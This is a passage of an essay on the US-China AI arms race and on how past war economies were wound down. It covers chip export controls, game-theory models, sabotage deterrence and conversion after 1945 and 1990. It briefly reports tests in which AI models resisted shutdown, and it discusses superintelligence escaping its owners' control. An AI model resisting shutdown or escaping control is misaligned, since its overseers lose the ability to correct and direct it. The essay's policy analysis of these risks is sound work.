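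Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, an essay urging the West to rearm, says Chinese manufacturers are expected to make 8 to 15 million drones this year. In December 2025, the Pentagon planned for 300,000 military drones by 2027. The comparison is loose because the Chinese figure covers all drones, most of them presumably for civilian customers. But the same factories could supply an army, and Ferguson says China also leads the world in the software that coordinates swarms. It lacks combat data for training military AI because it has not fought a war since 1979.

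China is weaker in chips. The state set up its main investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, and the fund's third and largest phase, in 2024, had capital of 344 billion yuan. So China wanted its own chips well before the United States restricted exports of American ones in 2022, although the restrictions have given it a stronger reason.

### How the American chip controls work

A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to export advanced AI chips to China. Under the controls that began in October 2022, BIS normally reviewed applications with a presumption of refusal.

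In 2023 BIS closed some gaps. It added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries to its list of restricted companies, so foundries needed a licence to deliver chips made for them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. From that November, exporters also needed a licence to supply any company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, even if its data centre was in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*.

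The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader and sorted countries into tiers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes its aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, before most of the requirements took effect, that it would not enforce the rule. That November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) also paused a rule that had extended the limits on listed companies to their affiliates.

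In January 2026 BIS went further and replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower power. The conditions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026):

- The exporter must show that no American customer will wait longer for chips because of the sale.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter ships to customers for use in the United States.
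- An independent American laboratory must test samples before export.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

China could buy chips two generations behind Nvidia's best, and American customers would get at least twice as many of them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the shipments had stopped but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, who had argued hardest for selling to China, had lost his job the week before.

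BIS had meanwhile moved to restrict the renting of computing power, since a Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can pay a data centre in Malaysia for time on one. Under BIS's mid-November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's score for computing power. That equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. By comparison, the United States has, on a rough estimate, more than five million AI chips.

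Suppliers will also need licences to ship to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials think diversion to China is likely. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report every month. The same rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

The US rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its authority, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to give it that authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January. The rule had not yet taken effect when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November.

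### Whether the controls slow China or harden the race

The controls restrict the spread of a technology, as a nonproliferation agreement does. But China never accepted them, receives nothing for complying and is the main competitor of the country that imposes them. In its January rule, BIS openly cites "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority".

There is some evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* in The Indian Express. Chinese companies also go to a lot of trouble to get round the controls, which they would have little reason to do if domestic chips were as good.

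The same efforts show how poorly the controls keep advanced chips from China. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* recounts an American indictment alleging that smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers while the real ones went to China. Researchers have also found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. Smuggling and renting chips take money and time, so even imperfect controls can slow a rival down, though it is unclear by how much. Ferguson thinks that the whole control effort has failed, that American and European companies helped to undermine it, and that China's AI industry can now sustain itself.

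Critics of the controls worry about their effect on Chinese policy. A Chinese official who reads that Washington means to stay superior has good reason to invest in domestic chips and little reason to believe American offers of mutual restraint. Beijing called the November rule "economic coercion" and said it broke understandings between the two governments. But the controls also give Washington something to trade, and some writers have proposed exchanging them for an AI safety treaty, an idea Ferguson rejects. The exchange would require an American government willing to give up the controls, and the November rule suggests that Washington is unwilling.

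The chip controls also complicate the usual picture of a military-industrial complex, in which suppliers encourage fear of a rival, because Nvidia spent years lobbying to sell to China. The US government was divided too. Trump said that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, did not want to damage relations with China. The Treasury and the National Security Council eventually wrote the November rule. Nvidia's board has since created a committee on national security and export controls. In this case, security policy seems to have overridden the commercial interests of the industry's most important supplier.

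### The choice in numbers

A small model helps show when two rivals would do better to stop. Suppose each government can either race or hold back, and scores each outcome by how much it values it. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. A government that holds back while the other races gets 0. Opinions differ most about the score for racing while the other holds back.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
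|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 or 3 | 2 |

Suppose each government gets 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 5 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. Racing is worth more for every value of *p*, so a government should race even when it is certain that the other will not. Both governments reason this way, and each gets 2 when it could have had 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

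If the payoff from racing alone is 3, the expected payoff from racing falls to *p* + 2. Holding back, with an expected payoff of 4*p*, is at least as good once *p* ≥ 2/3. In this situation, called a trust dilemma, both sides may still race, because a government that sees only a 60 per cent chance of the other holding back does better by racing. But reassurance can now work, because a government that becomes more confident in the other's restraint has more reason to hold back itself, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would just expect to race unopposed.

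This helps only if both governments are in the trust dilemma. If Washington scores racing alone at 3 and Beijing scores it at 5, Beijing will race, and Washington, expecting that, will race too.

The model also assumes that the two governments choose only once. Coe and Vaynman's theory of inspection has many rounds, so one side can punish the other for cheating. Even the prisoner's dilemma can allow restraint when it is repeated. A government that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, which is no better than getting 4 every round if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. The threat of punishment works only if cheating is detected quickly and the first success does not settle the contest. A government that expects the first superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field) to settle it for good will not be deterred by punishment in a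 later round.

### Why racing alone might be a bad bargain

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It first grants two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a version of the case for racing in 2024, when he urged a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority".

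Katzke and Futerman reply that if those assumptions hold, the leader is in danger too. China would regard an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project succeeded. The project would be very hard to keep secret. Spies who got in could help China keep pace by copying the work, while keeping them out would give China more reason to attack.

A country that avoided war could still lose control of the AI system it had built. Any system able to defeat every other military would be a mortal danger to its owner if it stopped following instructions. The advantage would probably be decisive only if the system improved too fast for rivals to respond, and that speed would also leave engineers no time to bring it under control.

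Finally, the few people who did control it would have as much power over their fellow citizens as over China. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this, although defending democracy is the usual reason for wanting to win.

Their payoffs are more lopsided than the ones above: 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With those numbers, a government should hold back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Inspectors would not have to be very good to provide that much confidence.

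Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. In it, American leaders see a 10 per cent risk of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they will build it. An agreement that brought the chance of China building it below 10 per cent would reverse the choice.

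The argument looks weakest on verification. Katzke and Futerman accept that nobody can verify limits on AI in general, but they expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the very largest data centres. An inspector who found such a data centre would still have to work out what it was for, since offices and armed forces use the same models. Their remedy would also stop only one kind of project, leaving the United States free to seek a general technological lead, which is the purpose of most of the military AI economy.

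### Why some want to keep the lead

The opposing view has official support. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the November chip rule as protecting American leadership "in the race for super intelligence".

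Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, make the fullest case against reversing the build-up. They think that China favours AI agreements because it is behind and would benefit if others slowed down. They expect a treaty to bind only the West, because American courts would make American companies obey it while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. Inspectors could not prevent this, in their view, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They conclude that the United States should deny China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise, and build as fast as it can.

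In the model's terms, Dodge and Hochberg put *p* close to zero. A value that low justifies racing in both a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma, so they do not have to prove that winning would be worthwhile. Someone who accepts everything *The Manhattan Trap* says about the dangers could still agree with Dodge and Hochberg if there is no way to verify what China is doing.

Their alternative has a similar weakness, though. Dodge and Hochberg list the smuggling cases and cloud loopholes themselves, as proof that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, and then rely on much stricter versions of the same controls to preserve the American lead. They also mention tests in which AI models resisted being shut down, but in recommending maximum speed they do not weigh the chance that an American system would escape control. (Anthropic's Claude wrote most of their factual survey, by their own account,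 so its details need checking.)

Ferguson reaches a similar conclusion from drone warfare. He argues that drone designs, explosives, chips and open AI models are already too widespread for governments ever to control fully, and that a treaty needing universal compliance would fail. He thinks the West has built too little and should imitate Ukraine, which makes 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. His argument applies better to cheap weapons than to superintelligence, which on most accounts would require enormous data centres.

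### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Google's former head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) look for a way to stop a race without relying on trust. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger it, and because neither side could verify the other's compliance. They also reject an American Manhattan Project for AI because satellites would spot it, much of its staff would have to be Chinese nationals, and China would not wait for it to succeed.

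Their proposal has three parts. The best known is deterrence through "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, modelled on mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Any state that tries to get far ahead in AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. They could start with spying and move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. They could then launch open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants and, as a last resort, fire missiles at them. Burying a data centre would not protect it, because construction would take three to five times as long, giving rivals more time to sabotage the work.

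The second part is nonproliferation, aimed mainly at terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track AI chips much as they track uranium, and would guard model weights, the files that hold what a model has learned. The United States and China could both want these measures, unlike the present chip controls. The third part is ordinary competition, including AI weapons, drones and domestic chip factories.

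The threat of sabotage lowers the expected score for racing alone. Suppose that a rival's sabotage succeeds with probability *q* and leaves the racer with 2 instead of 5. Racing alone is then worth 5 − 3*q* on average. This is less than the 4 from mutual restraint once *q* is above one third, and it falls to 3, the figure in the trust dilemma, when *q* reaches two thirds. A government can therefore prefer mutual restraint without believing that superintelligence is uncontrollable, if it believes that its rival's sabotage is likely enough to succeed.

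Hendrycks and colleagues say that this already describes the position of the great powers. They support the claim mostly by analogy, for example with the Stuxnet computer worm, which sabotaged Iranian uranium enrichment. They observe that training runs are unpredictable, which gives an attacker cover. But that unpredictability also means a government whose training run failed by chance might suspect an attack and retaliate. To reduce such risks, they want data centres far from cities, agreement on which attacks are worse than others, and inspections by AI systems that would report only whether a site was complying. Such inspections would solve Coe and Vaynman's problem of inspectors learning too much, if anyone could build such a system and both sides trusted it.

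Even if it worked, MAIM would limit only the most ambitious AI projects. Each side would need a large stock of cyberweapons to keep its threat of sabotage credible, and the third part of the strategy calls for more military AI. The two countries could therefore avoid racing to superintelligence and still have larger war economies than they do now.

### Whether "arms race" is the right description

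Some economists think that all these positions are wrong to start from the idea of an arms race. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that can make many countries richer at once. It argues that the arms-race idea is popular because people confuse companies with countries. A few American and Chinese firms are competing for market share in a nearly zero-sum contest, and observers assume that their governments are in the same kind of contest. The essay considers this idea harmful for other countries because it reduces national policy to choosing a side, when a country like Britain or Vietnam would do better to find out which foreign components and companies it depends on.

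If the Bennett School is right, the model exaggerates both the reward for racing alone and the loss from holding back alone. A country a year behind in the best AI models could still gain from using slightly older ones well. But AI also has military uses, as conceded in the essay, and governments act on the arms-race picture whether or not it is accurate. American exporters need licences because officials in Washington believe that picture. A Chinese planner who disbelieved it would still have to plan for a United States that acts on it.

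Nobody can yet settle which picture is right. For *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures and found none who felt confident about predicting the future. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. The paper lists several open questions, including whether computing power will decide national strength and how quickly AI will speed up military science. For example, a tenfold acceleration in undersea sensing from 2030 could produce a century's progress by 2040 and expose the submarines on which nuclear deterrence depends.

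Uncertainty about which dilemma applies favours racing. A government that thinks the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma equally likely should value racing alone at 4, the average of 5 and 3. Racing is then the better choice unless the government is certain that its rival will hold back, in which case the two choices are equal. Restraint could therefore become more attractive, even before any inspections, if both governments believed research showing that a lead in AI would be short-lived or dangerous to its owner.

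## How the war economies of 1945 and 1990 were wound down

The United States cut its military economy sharply after 1945 and again after the Cold War, and Russia's collapsed after 1991. A treaty was not the main cause in any of these cases. Only in the first case did much of the military capacity move to civilian work.

The U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* give American defence spending at the main turning points, without adjusting the dollar figures for inflation.

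| Fiscal year | Turning point | Defence spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Before the war | $1.7 billion | 1.7% |
| 1944 | Height of the war | $79.1 billion | 37.8% |
| 1948 | Post-war low | $9.1 billion | 3.6% |
| 1950 | Before the Korean War | $13.7 billion | 5.0% |
| 1953 | Korean War peak | $52.8 billion | 14.2% |
| 1956 | Three years after the armistice | $42.5 billion | 10.0% |
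| 1986 | Late Cold War peak | $273.4 billion | 6.2% |
| 2000 | After the Cold War | $294.4 billion | 3.0% |

### Demobilisation after 1945

Between 1945 and 1948 American defence spending fell by almost nine-tenths, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million. Defence's share of output in 1948 was still twice its 1940 level, as Higgs's ratchet would predict.

Preparations began well before the fighting ended. The government could cancel a war contract once it no longer needed the goods, and the Contract Settlement Act of 1944 required it to pay contractors promptly for the work they had done and the materials they had bought. Officials also had to clear half-finished weapons and government machinery out of factories, normally within sixty days, so that the owners could start making something else. They cancelled contracts worth tens of billions of dollars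 within weeks of Japan's surrender.

The government owned many of the factories as well. Private companies had been reluctant to build capacity they might not need in peacetime, so a federal agency, the Defense Plant Corporation, paid for roughly 2,300 projects and leased most of them to manufacturers. After the war, officials sold many of these plants cheaply. US Steel bought the Geneva steelworks in Utah in 1946 for $47.5 million, about a quarter of what the government had spent to build it. Because taxpayers took the loss, the new owners did not need military orders to recover the original cost.

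Manufacturers in 1945 also had plenty of civilian customers. American carmakers had built almost no cars for the public since February 1942, and families with good wartime wages and little to buy had saved a fifth or more of their income. Factories that had made cars before the war could return to making them and sell all they made. Unemployment averaged about 4 per cent in 1946, although it would have been higher if many women had not left, or lost, their factory jobs.

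As soldiers came home, some public spending shifted to supporting them. The GI Bill of 1944 paid for veterans' education and training and guaranteed loans for houses and businesses. According to U.S. Government Printing Office figures, spending on veterans rose from $110 million in 1945 to $6.3 billion in 1947, half of what the government spent on defence that year.

Historians and economists disagree about how much credit the planners deserve. Markusen and Hill, in *Converting the Cold War Economy* (1992), give them substantial credit, arguing that cuts after the Korean and Vietnam wars contributed to recessions because the government had dismantled its wartime planning apparatus. Goldman and Kapstein, in *Economic Conversion in Perspective*, dispute the common belief that massive conversion programmes moved the United States and the Soviet Union from war to peace.

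The comparison with Korea does not settle what roles planning and savings played in 1945, because by 1953 Americans had already bought most of the cars and refrigerators they had gone without during the war. Planning probably explains why the factories emptied so quickly in 1945, and savings explain why their owners had something profitable to make next.

### How NSC-68 and the Korean War made the military economy last

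Defence spending had already risen by half between 1948 and 1950, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, but President Harry Truman wanted to hold it at around $13 billion. NSC-68, the policy paper of April 1950 from which Melman dated the permanent war economy, recommended a much larger build-up in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb and the communist victory in China. It included no cost estimate, but its main drafter, Paul Nitze, thought the build-up would cost about $40 billion a year. Truman asked for estimates rather than approving the paper.

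North Korea invaded the South that June, and Truman adopted NSC-68 as policy in September. By 1953 defence spending was nearly four times its 1950 level. Much of the new money went to American divisions in Europe, bombers and nuclear weapons, which had little to do with Korea, so most of the reasons for the spending remained when the fighting stopped in July 1953. Spending fell by only a fifth over the next three years and then began to rise again. Defence's share of American output did not fall back to its 1948 level until 1996.

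On this evidence, fear of a rival restarted the build-up. Officials who wanted it had made their case in April but could not get the budget increased until a war seemed to prove them right. Domestic interests became more important later, after years of military spending. Markusen and Hill describe how military production became concentrated in particular regions, which made those regions vulnerable to cuts and gave their representatives a strong reason to oppose any reduction.

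### The American drawdown after the Cold War

The United States began cutting its military budget before the Cold War ended. Markusen and Hill date the decision to 1985, when Ronald Reagan's build-up had raised the budget by half in five years, after inflation. Existing orders kept spending from falling until 1989. The federal deficit averaged $206 billion a year between 1983 and 1992, according to *Introduction to the Historical Tables*, so the government had a reason to economise even while the Soviet Union existed. The Soviet collapse then removed the main argument against deeper cuts.

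US defence spending halved as a share of output between 1986 and 2000, partly because the economy grew quickly in the 1990s. *Defense-related employment and spending, 1996–2006* (Thomson 1998) reports that defence purchasing itself fell by about 23 per cent after inflation between 1987 and 1996. An essay in The American Prospect (2001) on why the country had failed to demobilise put spending in the 1990s at about 85 per cent of the Cold War average. The United States had cut an exceptionally large peacetime budget to slightly below the Cold War norm, even though the enemy that had justified those budgets no longer existed.

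Employment fell more steeply than spending. Thomson, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, counted soldiers, officials, contractors' staff and workers at their suppliers.

| Defence-related jobs, in millions | 1977 | 1987 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | 2.07 | 2.24 | 1.53 |
| Defense Department civilians | 1.02 | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Private companies | 1.65 | 3.54 | 2.12 |
| Total, including other agencies | 4.77 | 6.94 | 4.49 |

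Between 1987, the peak of the Reagan boom, and 1996, private companies lost about 40 per cent of their defence jobs, the largest share of any part of the defence workforce. But private defence employment in 1996 was still more than a quarter higher than in 1977, the low point after Vietnam, while the armed forces were a quarter smaller. The American Prospect similarly criticises Jacques Gansler, a former Pentagon official, for measuring from the 1987 peak to argue that government arsenals were harder to shrink than private firms.

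Military strategy also limited the savings. Researchers at the Brookings Institution had proposed relying on allies in any future regional war, which would have saved about $100 billion a year. Les Aspin had considered similar options as a congressman, but in 1993, as Bill Clinton's first defence secretary, he adopted a plan for the United States to be able to fight two regional wars at once without allies. Most independent analysts thought the country was extremely unlikely to need this ability, according to The American Prospect, but the plan gave the Pentagon a reason to keep forces and weapons acquired to fight the Soviet Union.

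### The "Last Supper" and the mergers

The Pentagon expected the industry to shrink by merging. At the "Last Supper" in autumn 1993, William Perry, then Aspin's deputy, told about two dozen executives to expect "a new low plateau" in spending instead of a brief dip, according to his later recollection, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. More than 75 companies eventually merged into the five that now dominate American weapons production.

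*A Just Transition?* (Powers and Markusen 1999), a study of defence workers in the 1990s, describes how the Pentagon reimbursed merging companies for many of their costs in return for promised savings on weapons. For five mergers that congressional auditors examined, the Pentagon expected to pay $775 million, about a tenth of it for severance pay and services for workers. The auditors found that savings had reached only 15 to 25 per cent of what the companies had promised.

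Mergers were supposed to remove surplus capacity, but Powers and Markusen found little evidence that they closed production lines. The number of large contractors that together made two-thirds of the Pentagon's weapons sales fell from 17 to 8, which gave each remaining contractor more bargaining power and more workers and districts to mobilise when Congress considered a cut. By the late 1990s Perry's successors had changed their minds about mergers. They worried that losing more competitors would raise prices and slow innovation, and they opposed a merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, as the Cato Institute's *Defense Monopoly* recounts.

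Exports also helped the companies stay in the arms business. The world arms market shrank by more than half between 1985 and 1995, but the American share rose from roughly a quarter to roughly half, so American companies sold about as much abroad in 1995 as in 1985. American workers gained less from these sales, because many foreign governments insisted on making some or all of the weapons in their own factories.

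### Why the conversion programme disappointed

Clinton took office in 1993 promising to use military savings for civilian technology, training and infrastructure. The government saved $81 billion on defence between 1993 and 1997 but used about 80 per cent of it to reduce the deficit, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. It spent the remaining $16.5 billion on programmes that it described broadly as conversion. They included $3.4 billion for soldiers and civilian employees leaving the Defense Department but only $159 million to retrain and re-employ people who had lost jobs at private contractors, by Powers and Markusen's figures. Private companies had cut some 1.4 million jobs, so the $159 million came to a little over $110 for each job lost.

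The best-known programme was the Technology Reinvestment Project, which received $1.4 billion between 1993 and 1997. It paid groups of companies to develop technologies with both military and civilian uses. Clinton presented it as a way to replace defence jobs with skilled civilian ones, but the Pentagon's research agency ran it, and some of its officials told trade unions that "this isn't about jobs". Members of Congress cut the programme's budget because they thought it was not military enough, even though more than 80 per cent of its projects had a strong defence focus.

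The project was meant to turn military firms towards civilian markets. About a fifth of its money, or $280 million, went into civilian technology. Over time the Pentagon narrowed the project's aim to bringing commercial technology into weapons, which became the only aim of the programme that replaced it. The Defense Innovation Unit later developed this approach in Silicon Valley.

In *Dismantling the Cold War Economy* (1992), the economist Ann Markusen and her colleague Joel Yudken had predicted difficulties. They argued that the aerospace, communications and electronics industries had grown up behind a "wall of separation" from ordinary commerce. The Pentagon paid for their research, guaranteed their sales and rewarded technical performance much more than low cost. This led to the loss of civilian skills that Melman had described, but Markusen and Yudken looked more closely at particular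 industries and regions.

Murray Weidenbaum, Reagan's first chief economic adviser, argued that if contractors were good only at making weapons, the government should cut its orders and let other companies hire their staff. The American Prospect cites counterexamples. Boeing developed its profitable 707 airliner from a military tanker, and many computer and chip companies that first depended on defence contracts later did far better in commercial markets.

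The wall between military and commercial production may also have been less complete than Markusen and Yudken thought. Kelley and Watkins call this separation an "assumption" and list Markusen and Yudken among the writers who make it. A supplier of machined parts, for example, can sell to Boeing's airliner and bomber divisions without learning a new trade. The wall seems a better description of companies that assemble whole weapons.

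Powers and Markusen also point to a lack of buyers, an explanation that applies on either side of the wall. The government had once created markets for new civilian industries as well as funding their research. A 1925 airmail law gave early airlines steady business, and the Pentagon bought many of the first semiconductors. In the 1990s the government funded research on electric cars and cleaner industry but placed few orders for the results. A missile plant in 1993 therefore had to find both products and customers, while factories in 1945 already had them waiting.

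Much of the harm from this failure fell on workers. Los Angeles lost 127,000 aerospace jobs, 45 per cent of the total, between 1988 and 1994. Powers and Markusen estimate that most of those who lost defence jobs between 1987 and 1997 ended up in work that paid less and made little use of their skills, and that a sizeable minority lost half their earnings or more. The estimate is approximate because they had no national sample and relied on case studies and smaller surveys. Workers who expect losses like these have good reason to campaign for the next weapons order.

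### How Congress managed to close bases

Bases posed the same political problem as factories, but for bases Congress found a solution. For about a decade after 1977, its members had blocked almost every major closure. Each base mattered a great deal to one district, while the savings from closing it were spread so thinly across the country that hardly anyone would campaign for them.

A 1988 law gave an independent commission the job of choosing which military bases to close, and a second law in 1990 set the procedure for rounds in 1991, 1993 and 1995. In each round, the Pentagon proposed a list. The commission held hearings, made changes and sent the list to the president, who had to accept or reject all of it. If he accepted, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution within 45 days rejecting the entire list.

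Suppose a list closes bases in 30 of the 435 House districts. In an ordinary bill, each of those 30 members could trade a vote on something else to save one base, and bases would gradually come off the list. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they have to persuade about 190 colleagues whose own bases are safe to give up all the savings from the closures. They can also vote against the list, tell their constituents that they fought it, and let it pass.

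The first four rounds closed 97 major bases. Markusen and Hill cite a Pentagon estimate that the 43 closures and 28 partial reorganisations planned in 1991 would cost $5.7 billion by 1997 and save $1.7 billion every year after that.

Politics still influenced the base closures. When the 1995 list included two large air force depots, in California and Texas, Clinton tried to save the jobs there by having private contractors take over the work on the same sites. Congress has allowed only one round of closures since, in 2005.

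Nobody set up a similar commission for weapons contracts. In the mid-1990s Congress added $11 billion to the military budget, mainly for Cold War weapons such as the B-2 bomber and the Seawolf submarine. Legislators had closed bases under a procedure that stopped them from protecting their own, but without such a procedure for weapons, they kept buying them despite the reduced threat. This suggests that Coe and Vaynman's view of domestic politics as a minor obstacle does not hold for budgets, though it may for treaties.

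### Why Russian industry did not convert

The Soviet Union devoted perhaps 15 per cent or more of its output to the military, more than twice the American share. In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev began a conversion programme in which ministries told weapons plants to make more consumer goods. After the Soviet Union broke up, the new Russian government, short of money and trying to control inflation, cut weapons orders by about two-thirds in 1992.

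In *The Price of the Past* (1996), the Brookings economist Clifford Gaddy argued that the Soviet system had hidden the real cost of its military industry. Planners gave weapons plants the best workers and materials at artificially low prices, so a plant could look productive while using up resources worth more than what it made. Many of these plants already made televisions and refrigerators as a sideline, but much of that output became unsellable once they had to pay market prices and compete with imports.

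Few plants closed, though market forces would have closed them. Directors expected military orders to return and kept their workers on, with wages that were tiny or went unpaid. Workers often stayed because the plant provided their housing, clinic and nursery, and because many lived in towns with no other large employer. The government lent money for conversion, but directors used much of it to pay wages. The younger and more employable workers left for trade and other private business, which was an unplanned form of conversion.

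Russian families could not keep the factories going by spending their savings, as American families had in 1945, because prices rose about twenty-six-fold in 1992 and destroyed those savings. Russia had also cut military demand faster than the United States did in the 1990s, and it had no growing civilian economy to absorb the workers and factories.

### What outside help achieved

Foreign governments worried more about poorly guarded nuclear weapons and unpaid scientists than about Russian factories. In late 1991 the American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Congress then provided roughly that amount in a typical year. Over two decades the Nunn–Lugar programme helped to deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroy some 900 intercontinental missiles. American–Soviet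 treaties had already required many of these reductions, so treaties contributed more here than in the rest of the Russian case. But Russia could hardly have afforded to carry out the reductions so quickly alone.

The programme did much less to convert weapons plants to civilian work. Only a small part of the money went to this, with few lasting results, and Congress had lost patience with it by the late 1990s. Destroying a missile was a definite task that American officials could pay for and check, but a new business in a former missile factory also needed customers.

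The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994, and a sister centre opened in Ukraine. The centres gave weapons scientists grants for civilian research so that the scientists would not have to sell their knowledge abroad. The Moscow centre eventually distributed more than $800 million and supported tens of thousands of scientists and technicians.

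Some evidence suggests that the grants worked. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that around a fifth would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were less willing. However, the survey measured only stated intentions, and grant winners may have differed from the others to begin with. The grants also left most recipients in their old institutes, so they did more to prevent the spread of weapons knowledge than to reduce Russia's own supply of it. Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015.

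The largest transaction was a commercial agreement of 1993, which became known as Megatons to Megawatts. Under it, Russia sold the United States the uranium from about 20,000 nuclear warheads as fuel for power stations. Bomb uranium is typically about 90 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while most reactors use fuel with less than 5 per cent. Russian plants mixed 500 tonnes of bomb uranium with uranium containing much less uranium-235 to produce about 14,400 tonnes of reactor fuel. American utilities used it to generate about a tenth of the country's electricity for much of the agreement's term.

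The governments expected the sale to be worth about $12 billion, and Russia had earned some $17 billion by its own count when the last shipment left in 2013. The agreement survived twenty years of worsening relations, probably because Russia earned hard currency from material it no longer needed and American utilities got reliable fuel. Inspectors could also measure how enriched the uranium was without learning how the warheads worked, so checking did not pose the dilemma Coe and Vaynman describe.

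### What ended each build-up and how much survived

Victory ended the American build-up of the 1940s. The American build-up of the 1980s ended because of deficits and then because the Soviet threat disappeared, while the Russian one ended because the state could no longer pay for it. A government cannot arrange any of these conditions to reverse a war economy, except perhaps by giving more weight to its deficit.

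Even thorough conversion left the United States able to rearm. During the war, Ford had built bombers in a huge government plant at Willow Run, near Detroit. Kaiser-Frazer made cars there after 1945 and military transport aircraft during the Korean War. A large civilian industry had skills and machines that could be turned back to military production, as Eisenhower's remark about makers of ploughs implies.

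Mergers after the Cold War preserved much of the specialised industry under fewer owners. American defence spending rose from $294 billion in 2000 to $553 billion in 2007, after the attacks of September 2001 and the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. Employment did not recover with spending. The Transition Security Project's *Labor of the US Military Industrial Complex* (2026) estimates that employment at military contractors fell from 3.2 million in the mid-1980s to 1.1 million in 2020, although the Pentagon's budget was 22 per cent larger by then. The group campaigns for moving military money to civilian uses, but its figures count against the assumption, common in such campaigns, that military jobs and budgets shrink together. Employment is therefore a poor measure of whether a war economy has shrunk.

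Russia's failure to convert its arms plants to civilian production later helped its armed forces. Export orders from China and India kept some of the best plants open in the 1990s, and others survived half-idle. Around 2011 the government began a rearmament programme worth about 20 trillion roubles over ten years. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it put Soviet-era factories on extra shifts and refurbished thousands of armoured vehicles from army storage.

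The 500 tonnes of uranium would be the hardest part of the Soviet arsenal to get back, since power stations have used nearly all of it. Russia still has hundreds of tonnes more.

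## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

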